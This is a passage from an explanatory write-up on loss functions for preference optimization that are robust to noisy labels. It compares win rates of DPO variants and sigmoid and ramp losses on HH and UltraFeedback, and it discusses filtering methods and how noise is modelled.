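The differences were smaller when the losses were used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly for one pass over 20,000 pairs. The table shows the model's win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and on UltraFeedback.

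| Loss | HH, no added errors | HH, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, no added errors | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO (logistic plus sigmoid) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

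Smoothing and correction did no better than plain DPO, even though rDPO received the true error rate. The sigmoid loss did better, and its lead over DPO grew as label errors increased, from 1.3 to 2.5 points on HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Part of the lead was there before the researchers reversed any labels, possibly because the original data already contained mistakes or because the shared setting of β = 0.1 suits the sigmoid loss better. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the generated answers, so they don't show how much results would change if training were repeated.

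Robust methods can also reduce performance on clean data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested several of them on a task where a language model writes reward functions from health workers' priorities. Plain DPO did best when no errors were added.

Other methods change how much particular pairs influence training. According to *PORT* (2026), filtered DPO removes pairs whose score gap under an existing reward model is too small, and Winsorized DPO limits the influence of outliers. Filtering reintroduces a separate reward model, with its overhead and errors, and it can discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are misleading. Afsharrad and colleagues note that a mistake in a graded label may shift the grade without reversing the preference.

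Nishimori and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely for every pair of responses, but they acknowledge that people make more mistakes when the responses are similar. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) came closer to this pattern by drawing 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, in which labels are most likely to be wrong when the two responses have similar scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula still described the scaling trend but fitted it slightly less well, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.
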